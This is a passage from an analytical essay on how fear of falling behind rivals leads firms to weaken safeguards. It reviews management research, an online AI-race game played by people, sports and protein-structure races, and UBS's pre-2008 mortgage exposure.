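# How fear of falling behind changes the risks organisations take with new technology

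## What fear of falling behind means and how it could change a firm's choices

Fear of falling behind is the belief, among the people who run an organisation, that a rival has overtaken them or soon will, and that losing will do them serious harm. It may change how much danger the organisation accepts when it brings out something new. *Missing the boat or sinking the boat* (Mullins and Forlani, 2005) uses an image that Dickson and Giglierano introduced in 1986. A new venture can sink the boat by acting and failing, or miss the boat by acting too late. Fear of falling behind is the fear of missing the boat, and it may make people careless about the risk of acting and failing.

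Believing that rivals are ahead may make organisations drop safeguards, meaning any test, limit, review or standard that takes time or money and lowers the chance or size of harm. Showing that this happened in a particular case requires evidence of three things. The managers must have felt threatened, whether or not the rival was really ahead. A particular safeguard must have weakened. The threat must also have caused the weakening, which could instead have come from bad pay schemes, ignorance or ordinary thrift. Possible examples include the Swiss bank UBS, which bought large amounts of American mortgage securities while trying to catch up with bigger rivals, and Boeing, which launched the 737 MAX when Airbus's A320neo was winning over its customers, but these facts alone don't establish all three conditions.

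### Three routes from fear to a weaker safeguard

Corner-cutting means skipping, shortening or weakening a safeguard to gain speed, revenue or market position. In the simplest case, fear of falling behind leads managers to knowingly accept more risk. They have an estimate of the danger and decide that the potential gain is worth it.

Decision-makers may also look less hard for risk. If they don't commission tests that might reveal problems or ask the engineers who have doubts, they never see a risk estimate that could persuade them to stop. Or the organisation may run out of time for checks. When early stages overrun and the launch date stays fixed, testing is squeezed because it comes last, without anyone deciding to drop any checks.

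These three effects leave different evidence and respond to different remedies. When managers knowingly accept a danger, they tend to leave memos and overruled objections. Reduced search leaves gaps in the file, and lost time shows up in the schedule. A heavier fine should work on managers who are weighing a known danger against a known gain. It does much less for a team that doesn't know the danger exists, although it might give them a reason to look. Real cases will not always fit one category. For example, a chief executive who sets an impossible deadline has, in a sense, chosen to lose the checks scheduled just before it.

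### Does a threat make managers bolder or more cautious?

The oldest answer in management research comes from Cyert and March's behavioural theory of the firm (1963). In this theory, managers set an aspiration level, the performance they treat as the line between success and failure, rather than trying to get the best possible result. They mostly leave things alone while performance is above that level, but if it falls below, they search for a fix and tolerate more risk in the fixes they choose.

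A firm can set the line between success and failure by its own past results or by the results of others. Gentry (2012) explained in *The impacts of performance relative to analyst forecasts and analyst coverage* that firms that look outward tend to compare themselves with similar organisations, such as industry peers, because this lets them judge themselves more accurately. The theory is relevant to fear of falling behind because a firm that measures itself against rivals can drop below the line when a rival has a good year, even if its own performance has not changed.

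Henrich Greve tested the theory on shipbuilders. In *A behavioral theory of R&D expenditures and innovations* (2003), he argued that firms launch innovations when low performance makes managers tolerant of risk, and he found that high performance reduced both research intensity and innovation launches. In *Investment and the behavioral theory of the firm* (2003), he found that high-performing Japanese shipyards also added production assets more slowly. Both sets of findings are consistent with Cyert and March's theory.

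Threat-rigidity theory makes the opposite prediction. In *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) reviewed earlier research on stressed individuals, cohesive groups and organisations in crisis, and proposed that all three react to threat in a similar way. Under threat, they argued, people take in less information through fewer channels, and control moves up the hierarchy into fewer hands. Both changes push the organisation towards the response it already knows best. In *Changes in the work environment for creativity*, a study of a company that was shedding staff, Amabile and Conti (1999) defined a threat in this theory as an external event that people expect to harm their vital interests.

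Researchers usually take this to predict less risk-taking, which seems right for bold new investments. I would be wary of inferring the same about safeguards, because a familiar response is not necessarily safe.

Rigidity preserves a firm's existing habits, whether those are testing thoroughly or shipping on the promised date and repairing later. The narrowing of information is also bad for safety in either kind of firm, because it is close to looking less hard for risk. A threatened company could make fewer daring bets and still become worse at noticing hazards.

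Staw and colleagues argued that this tightening occurs when a group blames an outside source and thinks it can win, a condition that later writers often forget. When people blame their own organisation's failings, or expect to lose, cohesion falls, dissent appears and control loosens. So a firm that has fallen behind but still hopes to catch up may be the least likely to hear its own doubters. Staw and colleagues also argued that rigidity can help when conditions change only gradually, because an old and successful response may still be the right one. They synthesised earlier work without collecting new data, and questions remain. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed the work that followed and still asked researchers to clarify which threats produce rigid responses, and under what conditions.

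James March and Zur Shapira offered a way to reconcile the two predictions. In *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (1987), they concluded that executives take risks but pay little attention to probability estimates, and that their risk-taking depends heavily on which critical performance target they focus on. In the model they built on this idea, managers performing below their aspiration level, or target, can focus either on that target or on the survival point, the level of performance at which the organisation fails. Managers take more risk as the gap to the target widens if they focus on the target, but become more cautious if they focus on survival.

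*Managerial Risk Preferences for Below-Target Returns* (Laughhunn, Payne and Crum, 1980) had reported consistent results several years earlier. It gave managers from the United States, Canada and Europe a series of choices, such as one between a certain loss of $10 and an even chance of losing $20 or nothing. The average loss is the same, so anyone who prefers the gamble is seeking risk. Overall, 158 of the 224 managers (71%) did so. One group of 75 also faced higher stakes and were told that a $20 million loss could bankrupt their firm. When bankruptcy was possible, 48 of the 75 avoided risk, compared with 34 when it was not, but the other 27 still gambled.

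Audia and Greve (2006), in *Less Likely to Fail*, looked for the same split among real firms. They followed 11 Japanese shipbuilders from 1974 to 1995 and treated factory expansion as the risky decision, because a yard cannot easily get rid of specialised machinery if demand collapses. They used size as a proxy for distance from failure. The smallest yard had 538 employees and the largest firm, Mitsubishi, had 78,104. When returns fell further below a firm's own past standard, small firms expanded less, while large firms either did not react or expanded more, depending on the measure of returns. The difference remained after they controlled for cash flow, so a shortage of money probably does not explain it.

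One of Audia and Greve's results makes this literature harder to apply to races. When they measured each firm against the average of its rivals, falling short had no detectable effect on expansion. They suggested that shipbuilders consider their yards too different to compare, and pointed to strong effects of rivals' results among radio stations, which are more alike. *Self assessment versus self improvement motives*, a pooled analysis of 99 studies, found that responses differ according to whether firms compare themselves with their peers or with the top performers, although the difference is clearer among firms that are above their target. In *Understanding heterogeneity in the performance feedback-response relationship*, Verver, van Zelst and colleagues pooled 154 studies and found that responses varied widely, although the field has a single standard prediction. This research therefore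 does not establish a general rule that firms take more risks when they fall behind.

Building a factory is also different from skipping a test. Peter Madsen's study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 comes closer to measuring safety. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, accidents were most likely when an airline's finances were close to its target, and the likelihood fell by 7% for every 10% that performance departed from the target in either direction. The pattern held for both 915 accidents and 5,829 lesser incidents. Madsen doubts that anyone consciously traded safety for the target; he thinks people take risks to reach a goal without noticing. If so, the risks came more from reduced search than from knowing acceptance. The finding is fairly consistent with March and Shapira, since managers are most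 likely to focus on a target within reach. However, the targets were based on each airline's own recent past, not on its rivals.

### A worked example

These theories concern managers' risk tolerance, meaning how much known risk they will accept for a given gain. A safeguard can disappear without any change in that tolerance. Suppose a firm is competing for a prize worth 100 and could skip a check before launch. Skipping gives it a 50% chance of winning and a 10% chance of an accident. Keeping the check gives it a 30% chance of winning and a 2% chance of an accident. Let L be the firm's own loss if the accident happens, and suppose that its managers simply compare average results:

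- Skip the check: 0.50 × 100 − 0.10 × L = 50 − 0.10L
- Keep the check: 0.30 × 100 − 0.02 × L = 30 − 0.02L

Skipping the check adds 20 to the expected prize and 0.08L to the expected loss, so it is worthwhile if L is below 250. The managers then hear that a rival is nearly ready, and come to believe that keeping the check would cut their chance of winning to 10%. Skipping now appears to add 40 to the expected prize, which makes it seem worthwhile for any L below 500. This change comes entirely from their belief about the rival, since their taste for risk and the odds of an accident are the same as before.

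The general rule is that skipping pays when L is smaller than the prize, times the chance of winning that skipping adds, divided by the chance of an accident that skipping adds. Different beliefs give quite different limits:

| What the managers believe | Chance of winning: keep / skip | Chance of accident: keep / skip | Skipping pays if L is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival is some way off | 30% / 50% | 2% / 10% | 250 |
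| The rival is close, but speed can still win | 10% / 50% | 2% / 10% | 500 |
| The rival is close, and speed barely helps | 10% / 20% | 2% / 10% | 125 |
| The rival is some way off, and skipping is nearly harmless | 30% / 50% | 2% / 4% | 1,000 |

The third row shows that more fear does not always mean more corner-cutting, because a firm that thinks it has almost lost gains little by hurrying. The choice depends on how much managers think skipping the check will improve their chances. The last row shows the effect of reduced search. Managers who never looked closely put the risk of an accident at 4% when it is really 10%, and that error moves the limit further than fear of the rival did. Lost time has no row because in that case nobody does the calculation.

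Fear changes the decision only where L lies between 250 and 500. Below 250, the firm would have skipped the check anyway, and above 500, it keeps the check even when frightened. So if a frightened firm skipped the check, fear may not be the reason.

Suppose the managers' belief is wrong, the true chance of winning with the check is still 30%, and L is 400. They skip the check because they expect an average result of 10 without it and 2 with it. The average with the check would actually have been 22, so skipping it lowers their average result by 12 and makes an accident five times as likely.

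A firm's mistaken view of its rival does more harm when other people bear part of the loss. Suppose an accident does 1,200 of harm in total and the firm bears a quarter of it, so L is 300. The firm would keep the check if it saw its rival accurately, but its mistaken view leads it to skip the check, which lowers its own average result from 24 to 20. Customers and bystanders bear the other 900, so the 8-percentage-point rise in the chance of an accident adds 72 to their average loss. They may get nothing in return if the prize would otherwise have gone to a rival with a similar product.

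The example shows that a change of belief can be enough to change a firm's choice, but it is crude. It leaves out the rival's reaction. If the rival skipped its own check too, that could cancel the gain in speed and leave both firms with the higher risk of an accident. And if March and Shapira are right about how little executives use probabilities, few executives reason this way.

### Why competition can also make firms more careful

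The same calculation can favour the safeguard. If customers can tell that a firm skipped the check, and care, skipping it may not improve the firm's chance of winning, which would remove the reason to skip it. Competition can also raise L through reputation, because a firm loses more from an accident when its customers can switch to a rival than when it is a monopolist. Liability raises L too, by making the firm pay for harm that would otherwise fall on others. But a firm cannot pay out more than it owns, so the prospect of a lawsuit may do least to deter a laggard that is already close to bankruptcy.

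Some evidence from airlines suggests that pressure can make firms more careful. In INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety*, Vibha Gaba and Henrich Greve described what carriers did after accidents that destroyed an aircraft. Less profitable airlines responded more strongly by selling aircraft, even though replacing a suspect model is expensive. Among carriers with above-average safety records, those with low profits increased their aircraft sales by 55%, compared with 29% for those with high profits. Among carriers with worse records, the less profitable ones were 50% more likely to sell, and bad press also influenced them more. The researchers' explanation is that a prosperous airline can survive another scandal but a financially weak one cannot.

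This is March and Shapira's point about survival again, except that here safety helps the firm survive. But senior managers decide to sell an aircraft in public view, after a crash has shown everyone where the danger lies. INSEAD Knowledge also notes good evidence that an airline's safety record declines when its margins are low, and raises the possibility that executives replace aircraft partly to make up for cost-cutting elsewhere. Firms under pressure may well strengthen the safeguards that customers and journalists can see while letting less visible ones weaken.

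### What each kind of evidence can show

Official inquiries into disasters are the best source on what managers believed about a rival and which of the three routes they took, because investigators can compel testimony and read internal messages. But these inquiries leave out firms that felt the same fear and dropped the same test without a disaster, as well as firms that felt the fear and kept the test. They therefore cannot show how often fear leads to harm. Hindsight also makes a warning look clearer than it was at the time.

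Statistical studies include firms that had no accident, but they measure competition or poor results rather than fear. Audia and Greve inferred a sense of threat from a shipyard's size and returns, without asking anyone who worked there. Economists can get closer to cause and effect with a natural experiment, an outside event that changes competition for some firms but not others. Even then, the event is likely to change profit margins, staffing and workload as well as how managers feel about their rivals, and any of these could cause a rise in accidents.

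Researchers can isolate the belief that one is behind by telling one group that it is behind and another that it is ahead, while keeping everything else the same. But they cannot put a whole firm in the laboratory, with its engineers, lawyers, regulators and years of habit. Laughhunn and colleagues at least recruited working managers, but they warned that their sample was not random and that people may behave differently when the choices are real rather than hypothetical.

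## Experiments, motor races and races to publish

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested whether people choose to drop a safeguard when a rival pulls ahead. They paired strangers online and had each play a company in a race for technological supremacy.

### A two-player race for £2

In every round, both players chose simultaneously between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. They could see each other's last move, progress, earnings and risk. Every race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The average race should therefore last nine rounds, although the instructions mistakenly said ten.

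The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. Choosing Unsafe also earned more points in each round. Against a rival who chose Safe, it earned 2.4 points instead of 1, and against a rival who chose Unsafe, it earned 2 instead of 0.6. But at the end, winners and tied players could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race, a risk that losers did not face. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds therefore faced a 30% chance of a setback.

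These rules create a strong temptation to choose Unsafe. In a nine-round race in the 60% group, two players who always choose Safe each end with 59 points. If one switches to Unsafe for a single round, that player wins the whole prize and can expect about 103 points after allowing for the setback. But if both always choose Unsafe, they tie again and can expect only 27 points each. In the 10% group, two players who always choose Unsafe do slightly better, with 61 points each, than two who always choose Safe.

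Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a player's taste for gambles, measured in a separate task, to predict Unsafe choices. Neither prediction held. Players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time, and their taste for gambles made no detectable difference.

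The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results. Its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time, a statistically significant difference. But they played later than the others, and 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. The lower risk may therefore not be the only reason for the difference.

The researchers found the result in the paper's title through exploratory analysis, looking for patterns after their predictions had failed. This is weaker evidence than a successful prediction, because anyone who tries enough comparisons will sometimes find a pattern by luck. The researchers analysed 2,888 choices by 338 participants in 172 pairs, leaving out the first round.

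The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In the simpler models, the odds of choosing Unsafe (the chance of choosing Unsafe divided by the chance of choosing Safe) were about 2.3 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe. For a player who would otherwise choose each option equally often, that means going from 50% to 70%. In a model that gave each pair its own baseline, the odds were only 1.3 times as high (p = 0.057). If there were no real effect, a pattern at least this strong would appear by chance 5.7% of the time, and researchers usually want that figure to be below 5%. The 2.3 figure may therefore partly reflect pairs in which both players were inclined to choose Unsafe anyway.

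The evidence on position is much weaker. In the fullest model, the coefficient for each step ahead was −0.296 (p = 0.048), but this applies only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. In that case, being one step ahead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by 26%, and being one step behind raised them by 34%. For example, if a player chose Unsafe 50% of the time when level, that would rise to 57% when one step behind. One step is a fairly large gap, because it requires one player to have made two more Unsafe moves than the other.

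If the player's own last move was Unsafe, the model adds 0.466 to the coefficient, which more than cancels the effect. Adding up the coefficients for each combination of moves gives four different relationships:

| Moves in the previous round | Coefficient per step ahead | Odds of choosing Unsafe when one step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | −0.296 | 26% lower |
| Own move Safe, rival's Unsafe | −0.078 | 8% lower |
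| Own move Unsafe, rival's Safe | +0.170 | 19% higher |
| Both Unsafe | +0.205 | 23% higher |

The last three rows are sums, and some of their terms could easily be noise. If we take the sums at face value, falling behind made players more likely to choose Unsafe only if they had just chosen Safe. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those in front were more likely than those behind to choose it again.

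Even the result in the first row depends on the choice of model. Without an adjustment for each player's opening move, the coefficient shrinks to −0.238 and is no longer significant (p = 0.113). It is also not significant in the model that gives each pair its own baseline (p = 0.064). In the simplest models, which assume that position matters equally after every combination of moves, the coefficient is positive but not significant.

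The rules guarantee that winners chose Unsafe more often than losers, since both players complete the same number of rounds and every Unsafe move adds half a step. People inclined to choose Unsafe therefore tend to be in front, which could hide a real tendency for players who are behind to take risks. This may also be why the effect of position looks stronger once the model accounts for the opening move.

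Under the rules, a player who is behind also has good reason to choose Unsafe without feeling any fear. That player can never catch up by choosing Safe, because the rival always moves at least one step. A player who goes on to lose cannot suffer a setback, so Unsafe pays that player more. Fernández Domingos and Han describe the pattern as consistent with fear of falling behind, but players who were only calculating their payoffs would produce it too.

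The researchers acknowledge that every participant faced a rival, so the experiment cannot show how people would choose without one. They also note that a setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas many real safety failures hurt other people.

I think the paper's title claims too much. The better-supported finding is that players tended to match a rival's risk-taking, whatever their own appetite for risk. This might make sense, because in a computer simulation of the same race, strategies that copied the rival's last move did best when the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. The best strategies opened with Unsafe at 60% and with Safe at 90%.

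### The chaser and the chased

Professional athletes compete for far more than £2, and some sports record both the standings and the risks that competitors take. In weightlifting, athletes announce the weight they will attempt. A heavier weight earns a higher score if the lift succeeds but makes failure more likely, so the announced weight directly measures the risk they have chosen.

*Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) uses 41,550 observations of 3,763 athletes at Olympic Games and at world and European championships between 1990 and 2006. Each athlete gets six attempts, and the ranking often changes between attempts, so the researchers could compare the same athlete at different ranks.

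Lifters in first place took less risk than those just behind them. The announced weight rose by 1.8 kg between first and sixth place, half the average increase between attempts. It then fell again, and below 17th place it was not significantly different from the leader's. Trailing lifters therefore took more risk mainly when they still had a chance of catching up, which Genakos and Pagliero point out becomes less likely further down the ranking.

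Leaders also performed worse than expected. Athletes were at least 10% more likely to lift their announced weight when they were in sixth place than when they were in first, and they failed more often at more prestigious or more intense competitions. The researchers suspect that pressure worsens performance. If the same is true of organisations, a threatened leader could have more accidents without choosing to take more risk.

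The findings from motor racing are different. Bothner, Kang and Stuart (2007), in *Competitive crowding and risk taking in a tournament*, studied crashes in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing organisation, from 1990 to 2003. They counted the competitors who could surpass each driver, which they called crowding from below. This crowding mattered more for crashes than the chance to pass the drivers ahead, which suggests that drivers take more risk to keep a place than to gain one.

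The two sports may differ because caution protects a lead better in lifting than in racing. A successful lift stays on the scoreboard, so a leading lifter can protect the position by choosing a weight that is almost certain to go up. A driver who eases off may lose the place. Leaders have a competitive reason to be careful only if it helps them stay in front.

Crashes are also a less direct measure of risk than announced weights, since one driver's mistake can wreck another's car. The evidence from NASCAR is mixed. O'Roark, Wood and Demblowski (2012), in *Tournament Chasing NASCAR Style*, found that accidents increased during the series' playoff races, but that the increase was unrelated to how far drivers were from the leaders of their group.

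Biathlon is perhaps the closest sporting equivalent to dropping a safeguard for speed. Athletes ski several laps and stop between them to shoot at five targets, losing time or skiing extra distance for every miss. Slowing down before the shooting range helps them to aim. Gürtler, Struth and Thon (2022), in *Competition and Risk-Taking*, measured how fast athletes skied the last stretch before the final round of shooting. They skied faster when more competitors were close, whether in front or behind, and when the gap to the nearest ones was smaller. Faster skiing led to more missed shots. The researchers also surveyed the athletes' attitudes to risk, and accounting for these did not change the main results.

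In Gürtler and colleagues' theoretical model, going faster makes very good and very bad results more likely without improving an athlete's average performance. Athletes who are behind always go faster than they would like, because an average performance will not win. Those in front may or may not do the same.

The rival's identity matters as well as the distance. *Going for it on fourth down* (2018) reported that teams in American football's National Football League took more risks against rivals than against other opponents. In a laboratory experiment with face-to-face competition, rivalry made people more physically aroused and focused them more on what they could gain, and both changes increased their risk-taking. Greve describes a 2018 study of Formula One by Piezunka, Lee, Haynes and Bothner, which found that drivers of similar age collided especially often if they also had similar status.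 They also collided more when the stakes were high, such as when highly ranked drivers neared the end of the season.

So neither laggards nor threatened leaders consistently take more risk than the other. Several of these studies suggest that people take more risk when a rival is close enough for a small change in performance to alter the ranking. This would also fit the theory of aspiration levels if athletes treat the next place up, or the place they already hold, as their target. The pattern suggests that a firm far behind or far ahead may be less dangerous than two firms that are almost level.

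### Deciding when a result is good enough

Unlike athletes, who can usually see the standings, scientists racing to publish often do not know whether anyone else is working on the same problem, so they have to act on what they believe. They fear pre-emption, or being "scooped", which means losing the reward for a project because a rival finishes first. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied the effects of this threat in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules.

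Their model has two scientists with the same idea. Each decides how much to invest in getting the project started and then, if that succeeds, how long to spend improving the result before publishing it. Neither can see the other's progress. The model uses these quantities:

- m is the time spent improving the result
- Q(m) is its quality, which rises with m but more and more slowly
- P is the project's potential, or how much a perfect version would be worth
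- a is the share of that value that goes to whoever publishes first, and b is the smaller share for whoever comes second
- π is the chance of finishing first
- r is the rate at which credit loses value with delay

The scientist chooses m to make the following as large as possible:

e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × [πa + (1 − π)b]

Working longer raises quality but lowers the chance of coming first. It makes sense for the scientist to stop when the percentage gain in quality from a little more work equals the combined percentage loss from delay and the higher risk of being scooped. If a and b were equal, being scooped would not hurt her and she could ignore rivals. She stops sooner when the gap between a and b is larger or a rival is more likely to be in the race.

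A project's potential multiplies the whole expression, so it does not directly affect the stopping point. It affects it indirectly, because promising projects attract more investment and so more rivals. The model therefore predicts that scientists will rush the most important projects and do them worst.

Hill and Stein tested this with the Protein Data Bank, an archive where most journals require researchers to deposit their protein structures. They focused on structures that researchers solved by growing a crystal of the protein, firing X-rays at it and fitting a model of the atoms to the resulting pattern. Researchers can get sharper data by spending longer on the crystal and a better fit by spending longer on the model. Hill and Stein's main sample contains 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind in the archive.

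They measured quality by combining three scores: how fine a detail the data can show, how well the model fits data the researcher set aside for checking, and how many of the protein's building blocks sit at implausible angles. The archive calculates or checks all three, so researchers cannot inflate them.

To measure potential, they predicted how often other papers would cite each structure in its first three years, using only facts scientists would have known beforehand, such as the organism, the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. The predictions explained only about 18% of the variation in citation rankings, so the measure is rough.

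They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. High-potential structures were about 4 percentage points more likely to be in a race, from a base of around 6%. Scientists finished them about two and a half months sooner, on projects that typically took 1.8 years from X-ray to deposit. The quality of these structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality follows a bell curve, a fall of that size would take an average structure down to roughly the 24th percentile.

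### Is it competition, or are important proteins harder?

To check whether important proteins were just harder to solve, Hill and Stein adjusted for the size of each structure, which strongly predicts quality. This reduced the difference in quality by only about 10%. High-potential projects were also lower in quality than other projects led by the same scientist, so the difference is not only due to careless people choosing important topics.

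The strongest check compares these researchers with structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that aimed to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. Only 19% of these groups' structures appeared in a journal article, compared with 83% of the rest, so the groups had less reason to worry about being scooped. As potential rose, the quality of their structures fell less than half as steeply as that of the other researchers' structures. The two slopes should have been the same if difficulty were the whole explanation. The difference between them is 0.4 standard deviations, which Hill and Stein treat as a cautious estimate of the effect of competition. The rest of the 0.7 could come from harder proteins, or from any competition the structural-genomics groups felt.

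The same comparison shows that working quickly is not always harmful. The structural-genomics groups finished more than a year sooner on average, partly because they rarely wrote an accompanying paper. On low-potential proteins, their structures were about as good as everyone else's.

Structures that ended up in a race took less time than others but were not detectably lower in quality, which fits less well with the other findings. Hill and Stein argue that their measure of racing picks up only cases where both teams had almost finished, so it is a poor guide to how much competition the scientists felt. They also used human proteins as a stand-in for competition, since these attract more races. Their estimates imply that the extra competition lowered quality by about 0.2 standard deviations. This estimate is valid only if human proteins do not differ in some other way that affects quality,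 which is difficult to prove.

Hill and Stein ran a survey experiment that changed only what people believed about their competition. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and randomly told them either that another team was probably working on something very similar or that probably nobody was. Those told of a likely rival planned to spend 11 months on the project, compared with 17 for the others. An index of the checks they planned to do before submitting was 3.4% lower, though the drop was between 5% and 10% for the more substantial checks, such as repeating the main experiment. Hill and Stein found broadly similar results in most of the other fields they surveyed, with 8,237 responses in total.

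These are answers about an imaginary project, and only about a tenth of the structural biologists who received the survey completed it. But random assignment means that the belief about a rival caused the difference in the answers. The scientists expected to do nearly all of the same checks in a third less time. In a real project, they might run out of time for some.

### What the rushing cost

A rough structure may be enough to understand what a protein does, but designing a drug usually requires more precision. Hill and Stein cite two thresholds for drug design, one for detail and one for fit. About 35% of the structures from outside the structural-genomics groups missed the threshold for detail, and 45% missed the one for fit.

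Other scientists often produced a better version of a structure later, which recovered about three-quarters of the quality lost to racing. The first improvement took an average of 3.1 years to appear. Improving a structure usually means growing a new crystal and starting almost from scratch, so scientists repeat much of the work.

To estimate the bill, Hill and Stein multiplied the number of repeated structures by the cost of solving one. The result was between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971:

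| Which repeats count | Number of structures | At $80,000 each | At $120,000 each | At $160,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All repeats | 54,816 | $4.4 billion | $6.6 billion | $8.8 billion |
| Those with some improvement in quality | 20,420 | $1.6 billion | $2.5 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Those with full improvement in quality | 18,963 | $1.5 billion | $2.3 billion | $3.0 billion |

The lower half of the range seems more believable. The top row includes repeats that did not improve quality, which are hard to blame on a rushed first attempt. Leaving those out lowers the maximum to $3.3 billion. Even that figure assumes that a more careful first team would have made the later work unnecessary.

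The estimate also leaves out some costs and benefits of racing. Poor structures may have delayed new drugs, but other researchers may have gained from having a rough structure early. Competition may also encourage effort and attract talented people, so Hill and Stein do not conclude that science has too much competition overall.

### How scientists misjudge the threat

Whether the fear is reasonable depends on how likely scientists are to be scooped and how much it harms them. Hill and Stein (2023) measured both in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*. They found 1,611 races in the Protein Data Bank in which two or more teams had independently deposited the same structure before any team could see the others' work. They compared the winners with the losers, and asked 915 structural biologists what they thought would happen in a similar situation.

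| | What scientists expected | What the archive showed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped between submission and publication | 25% | 3% |
| Chance of still publishing after being scooped | 66% | 85% |
| Loss of citations compared with the winner | 59% | 21% |

The scientists were too pessimistic on all three measures. Multiplying the first row by the third gives a rough estimate of the combined effect. They expected the threat of being scooped to reduce their citations by about 15% on average, but the actual reduction was about 0.6%, so they overestimated it more than twentyfold.

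Part of the gap may arise because scientists answering the survey thought of their most exciting work, which attracts more rivals. Hill and Stein still found too much pessimism when they repeated the comparison using the projects most similar to the one in the survey.

The 3% figure also comes from a field where people already hurry, so a team that slowed down while everyone else kept rushing could face a higher risk. Scientists who lost a race received 17% fewer citations to their later work, and those at the start of their careers received 32% fewer. Teams that lost earlier in a project could reduce the damage by adding more structures or by spending more of the paper on what the protein does.

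The model of when to stop shows how these errors could lead to rushed work. Suppose another month would improve a result by 2% but raise the chance of being scooped from 25% to 30%, and ignore any other drawbacks of delay. A scientist who expects to lose 59% of the credit if scooped would see her expected credit per unit of quality fall by about 3.5%, so she would publish now. If she knew the loss was 21%, the fall would be only 1.1%, and she would take the extra month. These numbers are illustrative. The survey shows that people can badly misjudge the threat even in a field they know well, but it does not show that the most pessimistic scientists rush most.

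Structural biologists once had an informal custom that reduced the pressure. If someone announced that they had grown crystals of a protein, others usually left them to solve the structure. Teams could still compete to grow the crystals, which depends heavily on luck, but the winner could then take time over the structure. The custom broke down as the field grew and fewer unsolved structures remained. Some journals, including *eLife* and *PLOS Biology*, now promise not to penalise papers because a rival published first. In the model, this brings b closer to a, which reduces the reward for hurrying.

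### What carries over to firms

Hill and Stein suggest that their results should apply in fields where competitors agree on which projects are valuable, losers fare much worse than winners, and extra time reliably improves the work. Some commercial races fit this description well. For example, two manufacturers may be chasing the same large order, the loser may wait years for another, and longer testing tends to find more faults. The effect should be weaker where several firms can share a market comfortably, or where safety depends more on good design than on patient checking.

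The structural-genomics comparison may be the most useful evidence for firms, because it involves professionals doing similar work under different incentives. The groups with less to gain from being first maintained quality better on important projects. A firm might get a similar result by not tying bonuses to launch dates, although these groups also differed from ordinary laboratories in their funding and mission.

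However, a firm that knows a fatal accident cannot be undone might be more careful than a structural biologist, whose protein structure another scientist can solve again. On the other hand, the players in the AI race and the biathletes bore the consequences of their own mistakes, while firms often bear only part of them, so those studies may understate how much risk a firm would accept.

Firms also divide up decisions that a scientist or an athlete makes alone. The executives who worry about a rival often don't run the tests. The engineers may see only an earlier deadline, and they may have no way to judge whether the threat behind it is real.

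Executives may judge their rivals better than structural biologists do, since they can often see competitors' prices and sales. But they usually know much less about unreleased products, and structural biologists face the same kind of secrecy. If firms do exaggerate the threat from rivals, they probably do it most about products that have not launched. To find out, researchers would need dated records of what managers expected a rival to do, which they could compare with what the rival did.

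## Banks, mortgage lenders and rating agencies before 2008

UBS, the Swiss bank that lost tens of billions of dollars on American mortgages, left a fuller record than most firms of how its managers saw their rivals. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission, the country's bank regulator, ordered UBS to investigate the losses, made further inquiries itself and published a summary, *Subprime Crisis* (2008). UBS also reported its own findings to shareholders.

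### A gap in the league tables

In 2005 outside consultants helped UBS review its fixed-income business, which traded bonds and other debts. A finance blog, The Recapitulator (2008), reproduced the shareholder report's account of the review. The business had been losing ground to leading competitors since 2002, and revenue in its main division had fallen since 2004. The consultants compared UBS with the top three firms in each product and found gaps in credit, commodities and securitised products, which are securities backed by pools of loans. They recommended investing in several areas, including securities backed by subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit records. They did not consider how much risk the bank could bear.

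UBS did trail its rivals in revenue, so the threat had a factual basis. But it was hard to do well in the comparison, because different firms could lead in different products, and a bank could do well overall while trailing the top three in most of them. The comparison also left out the risks rivals took to earn their revenue.

The UBS board set its investment bank ambitious targets for profit, costs and position against direct competitors, and UBS announced that it wanted to be a market leader. The investment bank had its best year ever in 2006, with a large contribution from fixed income, but its managers were still trying to close the gap with competitors.

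According to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, the board and top executives kept a conservative risk appetite from 2004 until the crisis began in August 2007. They repeatedly turned down requests for higher risk limits and refused some loans to heavily indebted companies. Some of the people the regulator interviewed saw a conflict between this caution and the growth targets, while others thought the existing limits left enough room to grow.

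Managers had to catch up without appearing to take much more risk, so any asset that earned money and looked almost safe would have been very attractive to them.

### The slices that looked safe

A collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, pools debts such as mortgage securities and sells claims on the payments in slices. Losses fall on the lowest slice first, so the top slice, known as "super senior", loses money only after the slices below it have been wiped out.

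UBS assembled CDOs and sold slices to investors. The super senior slices had the highest credit rating, AAA, but paid so little interest that they were hard to sell, so UBS kept them. By the start of the crisis it held about $50 billion of them, including some it had bought from other firms. Holding these slices had become a business in its own right. The shareholder report quoted in Salmon's *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds* puts the purchases from other firms at $20.8 billion.

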